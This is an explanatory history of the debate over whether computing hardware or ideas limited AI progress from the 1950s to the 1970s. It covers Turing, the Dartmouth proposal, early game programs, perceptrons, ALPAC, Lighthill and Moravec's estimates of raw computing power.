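# Was computing hardware the bottleneck for artificial intelligence? The decades since the 1950s and the problem of hindsight

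## What it means for hardware to be the bottleneck

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, following speech or proving theorems. It became a research field under that name in the mid-1950s, and for most of the decades since, its results fell well short of what its founders expected. Researchers have never agreed on why. Some thought computers were too slow and too small. Others thought the field lacked ideas, and that faster computers would not have fixed programs that took the wrong approach.

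A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose increase would speed progress most while the other inputs stay the same. In much of this report, Hans Moravec and John McCarthy represent the two sides of the debate over whether hardware was that input. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued from the 1970s onwards that AI advances about as fast as its researchers get faster hardware. McCarthy, one of the field's founders and Moravec's doctoral adviser at Stanford, thought that the machines of the day were probably good enough if somebody found the right programs.

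### Two counterfactual questions

Applying the definition to AI research in a given year, such as 1970, means asking whether researchers would have advanced faster with a much larger machine but the same ideas. It also means asking whether the ideas of a later decade would have helped them advance faster on the machine they already had.

Better hardware and better ideas could both have helped AI, though people often argue as if only one could. Computer chess is a good example. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) traces its improvement from dreadful play in 1956 to world-champion play in 1997. He credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring of positions and, especially, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that a machine could explore. Either the later ideas or the later machines would presumably have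 helped a chess programmer in 1960, but it remains an open question which would have helped more.

Neither question is about what is possible in principle. McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a short note on a paper by Moravec, makes three claims. McCarthy doubted that current ideas were sure to produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He thought that the computers of the time could reach it if programmed well enough. He also granted that the shortest path might well include the million-fold increase that Moravec wanted. These claims are consistent, despite appearances, because the first two concern what would suffice and only the third concerns speed. A lack of faster hardware can slow progress even if existing hardware would eventually be enough.

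The phrase "later ideas" also covers two different kinds of idea. Some ideas reach the same result with less compute (the amount of calculation that a program uses or a researcher has available). This is algorithmic progress, and giving such an idea to an earlier researcher is a lot like giving them a bigger machine. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models AI companies by multiplying the quality of a company's algorithms by its compute and treating the product as "effective compute". Other ideas are scale-dependent methods, which beat their rivals only when compute is plentiful. On the earlier researcher's machine, such a method might have been worth nothing or looked like a mistake.

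Nobody can rerun AI research from 1970 to test whether hardware was the bottleneck, so the answers mostly come from people who know what happened next. Psychologists have found in experiments that people who know an outcome tend to judge it as more foreseeable than it was. This hindsight bias can make whichever input finally mattered look like the one everybody should have been asking for.

### A formula for two inputs

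In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pressed Moravec for a "production function", a formula that would give the rate of successful trials from the speed of the machines and the number of researchers. Economists already had a general one. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts, and Whitfill and Wu apply it to AI research:

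$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here F is effective research effort, K is the compute used for research, L is the researchers' labour, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* defines it as the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that goes with a one percent change in the rate at which one replaces the other, with output held constant. "Constant elasticity" means that σ is the same whatever the quantities of the inputs. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the exponents break down and the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

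For the history of AI, the natural second input is ideas rather than hours of work. (In Whitfill and Wu's model, the effort produces better algorithms.) Nobody has a unit for ideas, so the following numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a field has 2 units of compute and 8 units of ideas, with equal weights.

| How the inputs combine | Output now | Output with compute doubled | Output with ideas doubled |
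|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (σ infinite) | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| σ = 1 | 4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| σ = ½ | 3.2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With perfect substitutes the formula is a plain average, (2 + 8) / 2 = 5. One more unit of compute adds half a unit of output, and so does one more unit of ideas, however much of either the field already has. A field short of machines can simply think harder. (Doubling ideas pays better in the table only because there are more of them to double.)

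With fixed proportions, output equals the smaller of the two inputs, which here is compute, at 2. Doubling the ideas adds nothing, while doubling the compute doubles the output until compute reaches 8. Beyond that point, ideas are the bottleneck and more compute adds nothing.

Fixed proportions are the only case in the table where the answer to one of the counterfactual questions is no. In the other three rows, more compute and better ideas would each raise output, though sometimes by very different amounts. At σ = ½, doubling compute raises output by two thirds and doubling ideas raises it by a ninth, so hardware is the bottleneck even though better ideas would have helped. Output at this σ also cannot exceed 4 while compute stays at 2, or 16 while ideas stay at 8, however much the other input grows. Moravec made a similar concession to Hanson. He wrote that other bottlenecks would emerge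 if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second, but he considered computer power the pacing factor under the circumstances of 1998.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an everyday example of the scarcer input limiting output. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti call this condition "weak links", meaning that the elasticity of substitution among tasks is below one.

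The size of σ for AI research is unsettled even for recent years, since Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the model lead to opposite conclusions. The model also needs more than two inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data as another input that could run short, and a historian who considers only machines and ideas can easily credit one of them with progress that came from a large new dataset.

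### MIPS and FLOP

Before the 1990s, people usually rated computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as fetching a number from memory or comparing two numbers. Moravec estimates that chess programs on ordinary computers use about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so a 1-MIPS machine would examine about sixty positions a second. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips to examine 200 million positions a second. By Moravec's estimate, an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match that speed.

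MIPS is a rough measure of computing power. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson, objected that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec answered that his benchmarks usually agreed within a factor of two. That is precise enough for claims about thousandfold gaps, but less adequate for comparing two machines of the same decade with similar speeds.

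A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Researchers now count FLOPs to measure the computation used to train a model. A processor that performs 100 trillion of them per second performs 3.6 × 10^17 in an hour. A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has driven, whereas MIPS (millions of instructions per second) is a rate, like the car's speed.

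The distinction matters because a slow computer can do the work of a fast one if given more time, up to a point. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. On a 1-MIPS machine, if the program had fit in memory at all, the same run would have taken 250 weeks, or nearly five years. A researcher could wait that long for one result, but could not test many ideas that way. Slow hardware can therefore cause a shortage of ideas, and an observer at the time would see the shortage without seeing its cause.

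### Whose computer?

People who refer to "the computers of the 1970s" often don't distinguish between the largest computer in existence, the computer a laboratory could afford, and the share of that laboratory's computer that one program received. These can differ in computing power by factors of thousands.

According to Moravec, the most powerful experimental supercomputers in 1998 delivered a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, while an individual AI or robotics program had about 500 MIPS. The supercomputers were not available for AI research. Moravec told Hanson that most of them were in nuclear weapons laboratories or at the National Security Agency, and that even the weather service had less powerful machines.

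Moravec (1998) claims that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS of computing power from 1960 to 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred-thousand-fold. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. (His journal paper gives a few million dollars for the 1960s machines.) The price of computing fell about as fast as spending per machine, so the power available to a typical program stayed about the same. This plateau is central to his case, and the figures behind it are his own.

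How much of a machine's power one program received is harder to determine. Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Facilities* (1976) describes a time-sharing system with two central processors, on which each user's program competed with everyone else's. Moravec rates the PDP-10, the standard AI machine of the 1970s, at just under 1 MIPS and the Sun-3 workstation of the mid-1980s at about 1 MIPS. But a whole laboratory shared the PDP-10, while one researcher could have a Sun-3 to himself, so the power available to a single program may well have risen during years in which Moravec's chart is flat.

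A large machine also does not always deliver its nominal power. In 1992 Moravec tried to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that in half a dozen attempts he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

Hanson pointed out that the plateau argument depends on whether the median researcher's machine or the best machine available to any AI researcher determines the pace of progress. In the first case, a funder should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In the second, Moravec needed evidence about how powerful the best machine was between 1960 and 1990. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to one percent of the sites would have given them a hundredfold gain, worth about seven years, and that the political fallout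 would probably have cut funding by 90 percent.

A few days later Moravec tried a small model in which a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and so does each of their 100-MIPS workstations. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year, so the workstations become fast enough in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and buys them supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the necessary trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This was a considerable concession from the chief advocate of computing power, since it treats machines and researchers as complements. Hanson replied that the model still did not specify how many trials were needed or how that number varied with the number of researchers.

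### Speed and memory

A computer also needs enough memory for the program and its data. Moravec divides memory by speed to get the time a machine needs to run once through its own memory. One megabyte per MIPS gives one second. The first Macintosh, released in 1984, had an eighth of a megabyte and half a MIPS, which gives a quarter of a second. Its owners thought it was fast, but it could hold only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes, which gives eight seconds, and it was intolerably slow with programs large enough to fill its memory.

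"A much larger machine" in the first counterfactual question could therefore mean more speed, more memory or both, depending on the program. In 1976 the Stanford laboratory's main memory was about 524,000 words of 36 bits, or roughly 2.4 million bytes, shared by all its users. A program that needed ten million bytes would have gained little from a faster processor there. Researchers at the time knew that their needs differed. Bell and Freeman, who edited a 1971 study of the ideal computer for AI research, warned that there might be no feasible solution, partly because styles of computing varied so widely.

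### Kinds of program, and training against inference

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach in the field's early decades, uses programs that reason with explicit rules and symbols written by people, such as medical rules that link symptoms to diseases. Much of the computation goes into searching through possibilities, and their number grows exponentially with each step. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. In a game with thirty moves per turn, a program that checks every possibility can search only one move further in the same time on a machine thirty times faster. A neural network consists of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a result. The program learns these strengths from data instead of having them set by hand.

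Training sets a model's internal numbers from data, and inference runs the finished model. The two can need very different machines. In 1998, Moravec gave the example of speech recognition, where developers trained a program over months or years and every customer's copy then arrived "fully educated". He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside the robot. So the modest machine that runs a program is poor evidence of the hardware its makers needed.

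Researchers also need compute for the experiments that come before the final training run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that people most often take "compute" to mean training compute and only sometimes experimental compute, although a shortage of experimental compute could also hold AI back. A laboratory in 1975 might have had a computer that could run a finished program and even train it once in a few weeks. That computer would still have been far too slow if researchers had to make a hundred failed attempts before finding the program.

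## The 1950s and 1960s: founders who thought programs were the obstacle

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years programmers would make computers play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. He assumed these computers would store about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

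### Turing on storage, speed and programmers

Any digital computer can imitate any other if it has enough storage and time, so for Turing the hardware question was how much of each a machine would need. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000 binary digits. He estimated that the imitation game would need about 6,000 times as much storage, but he thought engineers could already build a store of 10^7 digits with the techniques of 1950. He reached the figure for the game by starting from the lower estimates of the brain's storage and supposing that most of it held visual impressions, which a typed conversation does not need. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 digits.

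Turing was less worried about speed. The parts of a 1950 machine comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he treated this as a margin of safety. He thought the machines probably did not need to be any faster.

This was the weakest step in Turing's argument, because it compared one machine part with one brain cell. A brain has billions of cells working at once, while a computer of 1950 carried out one instruction at a time. If a machine simulated five billion cells in turn, each at a thousand times its natural speed, one second of brain activity would take five million seconds, or about 58 days. Turing believed that only a very small fraction of the brain's storage served the higher kinds of thinking, which would shorten the time, but he did not say how small.

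Turing thought the remaining problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He based this on his storage estimate, since together they would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits (60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits), roughly enough to fill the store.

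Turing wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a simple program that could learn as a child does and then teaching it. He warned that nobody would find a good child program at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Each failed candidate would use up computing time, which Turing did not explicitly allow for in his margin of safety.

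### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years later, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer meeting at Dartmouth College, in a proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. They nevertheless held that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

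This claim concerns the bottleneck in 1955 and is narrower than Turing's. It allows for hardware becoming the bottleneck as soon as the programs improved. The proposers also saw how that might happen, and their list of topics included a theory of the size of a calculation. If a computer can check an answer to a problem, it can in principle solve the problem by trying all possible answers in order. The proposers called this method inefficient and wanted a way to measure how inefficient it was.

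They had very little experience to go on. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM had helped to design a large commercial computer, the IBM 701, and had used computers to simulate networks of nerve cells. McCarthy (1989) recalled in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* that he had learned to program that same summer. In the same lecture he remarked that Turing died in 1954, about a year before the proposal, and that computers were not yet good enough to do much AI when he died. So few people had tried to write intelligent programs that there was little doubt they couldn't yet do it, but nobody had tested whether the machines could have run such programs.

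### The machines and who could use them

The IBM 704, introduced in 1954, ran about 40,000 instructions a second (0.04 MIPS), according to Chess Programming Wiki's *IBM 704*. Its smallest memory held 4,096 words of 36 bits, or about 18 kilobytes. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) PDP-1, from the end of the 1950s, performed about 100,000 additions a second on shorter words. DEC's PDP-6 of 1964 performed about 250,000 a second on 36-bit words and supported a much larger memory.

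The PDP machines mattered to AI researchers less for their speed than for the way people used them. Early manufacturers assumed that a customer would run one long numerical program and that writing it was secondary. McCarthy realised that an AI researcher might spend almost all his time developing the program, and needed a terminal in his own office. Researchers could get only half an hour at two in the morning, or a place in the queue for a deck of punched cards. McCarthy therefore proposed time-sharing, in which a large computer switches rapidly among many users, and he helped to demonstrate it on a PDP-1 in 1962. Digital's engineers, several of them former MIT students, built the PDP-6 for time-sharing from the start.

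This complicates the Dartmouth diagnosis, since a shortage of machine time can look like a shortage of programs.

### Logic, checkers and chess

McCarthy thought the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, was the most interesting work at the 1956 meeting. It searched for proofs in elementary logic by working backwards from the theorem, using rules of thumb modelled on how students find proofs. It ran on the RAND Corporation's JOHNNIAC computer, which had about as many words of fast memory as a small 704. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Most of the other attempts ended when the program ran out of time or memory, which seems like a hardware limit.

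The logician Hao Wang showed that hardware was mostly not the limit. In 1958 he wrote a program for the IBM 704 that used a different, systematic procedure for the same branch of logic. It proved more than 200 theorems from the *Principia* in about three minutes, not counting the time spent reading cards and printing results. The IBM 704 was of the same generation as the machine Newell and Simon had used, so a better method had removed the limit. Newell and Simon could fairly reply that they wanted to imitate human problem solving, not prove theorems as fast as possible. Wang's procedure also relied on a mechanical test for truth that exists for this part of logic but not for most of mathematics.

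Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he began at IBM, is more mixed evidence. It looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting boards by adding up weighted features, such as the number of squares a player could move to. It learned by adjusting the weights. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that this kind of learning was fast at first and then reached a plateau. He blamed the list of features, which he had compiled himself with help from expert players who mostly could not put their knowledge into words. He had made no progress towards a program that could find new features on its own.

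Samuel had made a great deal of progress with the search by using alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Once one reply shows that a move is bad, the program need not examine the other replies. Samuel gave the example of a search ten moves deep, counting each player's turn separately, with eight possible moves at every turn. A full search would examine about a billion boards, which he estimated would take more than 1,000 hours. With ideal pruning, the program examines about 66,000 boards in roughly five minutes and chooses the same move. Without pruning, finishing in that time would require a computer about 16,000 times faster. Ideal pruning requires the program to examine the best moves first, which it cannot quite do, but Samuel thought that savings of a thousandfold or more were easy to get in real games.

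Even so, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail in 1965, and drew a hurried fifth game across the board. Samuel blamed the list of features, an explanation that fits the learning plateau well but the defeats less well. The University of Alberta's program Chinook became world man-machine champion in 1994 with about 25 features, also made by hand, but it searched far more deeply and had a database of solved endings. Method therefore limited what Samuel's program could learn, while speed and memory had much more to do with how well it played. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* argues that his success gave people the false impression that checkers was solved, and that researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

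Alex Bernstein's 1957 chess program for the IBM 704 reached the limits of its hardware much sooner. According to Chess Programming Wiki, it considered the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four turns ahead, which gives 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions. Computer History Museum's *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958) gives the same total and reports that the machine took eight minutes to examine them, or about six positions a second. A typical chess position has around thirty legal moves, and at that rate examining all of them to the same depth would have taken about 40 hours for one move.

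According to Ginger_GM's *The History of Computer Chess*, Bernstein's program also overflowed the computer's memory, and he rewrote it to follow only the promising moves. The rewritten program could play a complete game, but novices could beat it, according to the Computer History Museum's *First Tests*.

Here speed and memory clearly forced the choice of method, but a better method was also available. McCarthy remembered recommending alpha-beta pruning to Bernstein at the Dartmouth meeting in 1956 and failing to convince him. If moves are examined in the ideal order, alpha-beta can search all thirty moves to a depth of four by scoring about 1,800 final positions. Bernstein's program scored 2,401 while ignoring most of the legal moves. A real program would have fallen well short of that ideal, but either alpha-beta or a much faster 704 would still have helped a good deal.

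Ten years later a chess program at MIT, Mac Hack Six, ran on a PDP-6 and had both. *Computer Chess and Search* rates it above all earlier programs and most casual players, and mentions its better move ordering, better scoring and table of positions it had already seen. The PDP-6's processor was about six times as fast as the 704's. Nobody seems to have measured how much each change contributed, and the table was a programming idea that also needed memory.

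### I. J. Good's ultraparallel machine

Not everyone in this generation thought ordinary computers would be adequate. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that better computers and better programming techniques were both speeding up progress, "especially the latter". But he suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that the machine might need a structure like the brain's, with many parts working in parallel.

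Good made the case with numbers in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and revised in 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. He took the human cortex to have about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He expected electronic parts to become perhaps a million times faster than neurons, a thousand times the advantage Turing had claimed, but thought even this too little to make up for the brain's parallelism. With that advantage, a second of brain activity would take about an hour and twenty minutes in the crude calculation above. He therefore thought the first such machine would probably be "ultraparallel" and contain a very large artificial neural network. He suggested connecting its units by tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the accuracy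 of the tuning representing the strength of a connection.

Good's other argument concerned memory. He estimated that a person learns no more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the early 1960s could already store that many. But it could not quickly find the right one from a few clues. He guessed that only a machine with millions of units working at once could compete with human recall.

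He acknowledged that neurons are unreliable, so the brain may perform many more operations than a computer made of reliable parts would need, and that parallel hardware might therefore turn out to be unnecessary. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain and body would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would provide even a small part of that before seeing a working machine. He also thought hardware would not be enough, because designers first had to understand more about the brain, or about thought. Much of his paper is a theory of how networks of neurons might store meanings. In 1962 he had suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that reaching a baby's intelligence would then mostly require paying for a larger machine.

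### The perceptron and XOR

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, was meanwhile building small neural networks. His perceptron had a grid of light sensors, a layer of units with fixed connections to the sensors, and an output unit with adjustable connections to that layer. Whenever the output was wrong, the learning rule slightly strengthened or weakened the adjustable connections. In 1958 Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM 704, and it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. He then built one in hardware, with 400 sensors and 512 units in the middle layer. Electric motors turned dials to adjust the strength of its connections.

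The learning rule will eventually find a setting of the adjustable connections that gives the right answers, if one exists. Marvin Minsky, by then at MIT, and his colleague Seymour Papert asked when such a setting exists. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that none exists for some simple tasks.

The standard illustration is "exclusive or", or XOR. The machine gets two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Take a single unit that multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and answers 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold θ. The four cases require:

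$$\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0 \le \theta\\
(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1 > \theta\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2 > \theta\\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights work, so a faster computer would have kept adjusting them without ever finding a solution.

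Two more units solve the problem. One outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and the other outputs 1 only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second result from the first. Rosenblatt's fixed layer could contain such units by luck or by design, so his machine could compute XOR. Minsky and Papert's argument was about larger tasks. The larger version of XOR is parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points is odd. They proved that at least one fixed unit must take input from every point, however many units the perceptron has. If each fixed unit fires only when all the points in its set are lit, the perceptron needs a unit for every possible set. For 400 points that is 2^400, or about 10^120, which no improvement in hardware could supply. With other units in the middle layer, each testing whether at least a certain number of points are lit, 401 units are enough.

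A larger computer in 1969 would have allowed finer grids, more fixed units and faster training, which would have improved results on tasks that a perceptron could do in principle. Researchers still would not have known how to train the middle layer. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but they made what they called an intuitive judgement that extending the research to them would be "sterile".

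The missing method was backpropagation, which researchers took up widely only in the 1980s. It typically needs a few hundred passes through the four cases to learn XOR. At a generous thousand instructions per case, 600 passes take 2.4 million instructions, or one minute on an IBM 704. This clearly answers the second counterfactual question from the previous section for XOR, since the later idea would have worked on the earlier machine.

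A researcher who discovered backpropagation in 1960 could have solved XOR quickly, but might then have waited many years for a computer on which the method did anything useful. In a 1962 note, Good passed on Robert Fairthorne's warning that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading when the number of components was too small. Samuel had left neural networks aside for a related reason, since the ones that people could build or simulate were tiny compared with those of animals.

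### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Translation was the first language task on which governments spent large sums. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. By the mid-1960s the American agencies funding the research wanted to know what it had achieved, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it.

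In its 1966 report, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) found that unedited machine translations were hard to read and sometimes wrong, and that having people correct them made the process slower and more expensive than ordinary human translation. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and recommended research on language itself and on tools to help human translators. American funding for translation programs fell sharply after the report.

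The committee did not simply ask for faster computers because much of the delay and expense came from the human editors, and an instant translation with the same mistakes would need the same editing. The programs made these mistakes because they lacked the necessary knowledge. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had given the best-known example in 1960, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that boxes do not fit inside writing pens, and so takes "pen" to mean a child's playpen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar has no basis for choosing between the two meanings, however fast it runs. Good had similarly agreed with the linguist Margaret Masterman that nearly perfect translation would require a deep analysis of meaning.

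Larger computers would have held larger dictionaries and reduced the machine's share of the cost of translation. They might also have made it possible for programs to learn from millions of sentences that people had already translated. That approach came decades later, and it needed large collections of machine-readable text as well as computing power. ALPAC was right about the programs it judged, which followed handwritten rules, but it had no evidence about methods that nobody could yet try.

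### How good the founders' evidence was

*AI prediction case study 1*, which examines the Dartmouth proposal, recommends judging old claims only by what people knew at the time. By that standard, the proposal's claim that machine capacity was not the main obstacle looks sound. In the following decade, alpha-beta pruning cut the work of searching a game by a factor of a thousand or more, and Wang solved in three minutes a problem that had been too much for another computer. Processor speed rose sixfold from the IBM 704 to the PDP-6, also about a decade. The fastest machines improved considerably more, but for logic and board games it was reasonable to look for better ideas first.

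Logic and board games are also problems that a small computer can handle, and this biased the evidence. A researcher in 1960 could run a checkers program and see how much a better method helped. Nobody had comparable experience with vision or everyday language, for which the brain uses enormous numbers of cells at once. Turing could have made Good's comparison in 1950, since scientists already knew that the brain had billions of neurons, and he had less excuse than the Dartmouth group for dismissing speed. He also assumed that engineers would supply whatever else the job required. They did, but if Moravec's one-MIPS plateau is right, the typical AI program benefited little between 1960 and 1990.

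The founders were least accurate when they used their view of the current obstacle to predict a date. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *ComputerChess History* attributes the failure of that prediction to a gross underestimate of the complexity of human thought. Hardware mattered at least as much, since Deep Blue examined about 30 million times as many positions per second as Bernstein's program.

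Nobody could have worked this out in 1958, because nobody knew whether a champion's play corresponded to a search six turns deep or twelve. With ideal pruning and thirty moves per position, a search twelve turns deep, roughly what Deep Blue managed, requires examining about 1.5 billion positions. At six positions a second, the 704 would have needed around eight years for one move. A search six turns deep requires only 54,000 positions, which would have taken the 704 two and a half hours. A computer fifty times faster could have done it in three minutes, a normal pace for tournament chess, and it was sensible to forecast a gain of that size within ten years.

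## The 1970s: Moravec's case for computing power and McCarthy's reply

By the early 1970s the founders' forecasts had failed, and funders of AI research wanted to know why. In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more grant applications, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, the computer that most American AI researchers used. The Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) contains his survey and comments from other scientists. British confidence in AI did not recover for almost a decade after it appeared.

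### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill thought that programs for practical tasks and computer models of the brain had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped. He was much harsher about robots and general problem-solving programs. As a mathematician, he singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the disappointments.

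His version of the problem concerned a program's store of knowledge. Suppose a program knows 100 facts and needs a proof with five steps, each using one of the facts. If it tries every sequence, it must test 100^5, or ten billion. At a thousand instructions per sequence, a 1-MIPS machine would take nearly four months. With 1,000 facts, it would take about 32,000 years. A machine a million times faster would take twelve days for 1,000 facts, but over 3,000 years for 10,000. Lighthill reported that the people most involved in theorem proving blamed the combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

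More generally, a program that chooses among b possibilities at each of d steps has b^d sequences to examine. A faster machine can examine more of them, while a better method can reduce b. With ten possibilities per step, a machine a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time. Cutting the ten possibilities to three shrinks a twelve-step search from a trillion sequences to about 530,000. This is a reduction by a factor of nearly two million, and the factor grows with the length of the search. Lighthill therefore had good reason to blame the combinatorial explosion on the field's methods rather than its machines.

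In his view, the methods that worked relied on large amounts of human knowledge about one kind of problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out a molecule's structure from the measured masses of its fragments. He considered this dependence a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI, since people had supplied the intelligence.

In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. The Dartmouth proposal supports him, since it included a theory of the size of a calculation among its topics. The word "heuristic" usually meant any device for reducing the explosion. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving, but he thought the great difficulty was representing knowledge of the world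 in a program. He and Lighthill disagreed about what AI was for, but neither thought its main problem was a lack of faster computers.

Lighthill's survey nevertheless contains signs of a hardware shortage. Terry Winograd's program at MIT used typed English to discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, and Lighthill noted that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation. He listed limited computing power among the reasons robots were still confined to chessboards and table tops. He also found it discouraging that a program needed so much computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes.

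He expected the explosion to prevent anyone from extending Winograd's methods to a much wider world, and he may well have been right, since the program relied partly on theorem proving. But the argument does not apply to the kind of work on which Moravec built his case, such as the early stages of vision. Filtering a picture to bring out its edges takes work proportional to the number of pixels, so a machine a thousand times faster can filter a thousand times as many pictures in the same time.

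### Moravec's arithmetic

In 1976 Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, working on computer vision. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he tried to calculate how far the PDP-10 fell short of the human visual system.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image as a million pixels. Nerve cells near the retina perform simple operations across the whole image, such as detecting edges or motion. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one such operation, so he assumed it applies a thousand operations to each image. The eye can process about ten images per second, which gives 10,000 million-pixel operations per second.

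Moravec estimated the computer's speed from one operation, subtracting from each pixel the average of its neighbours. On a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, about a sixteenth of a million, this took a PDP-10 at least ten seconds in carefully written machine code, with no other users. A million pixels would therefore take 160 seconds. To match the eye, the machine would have had to do the million-pixel operation 10,000 times a second, so it was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, he divided this figure by ten, rounded down, and estimated that human vision would require 100,000 PDP-10s.

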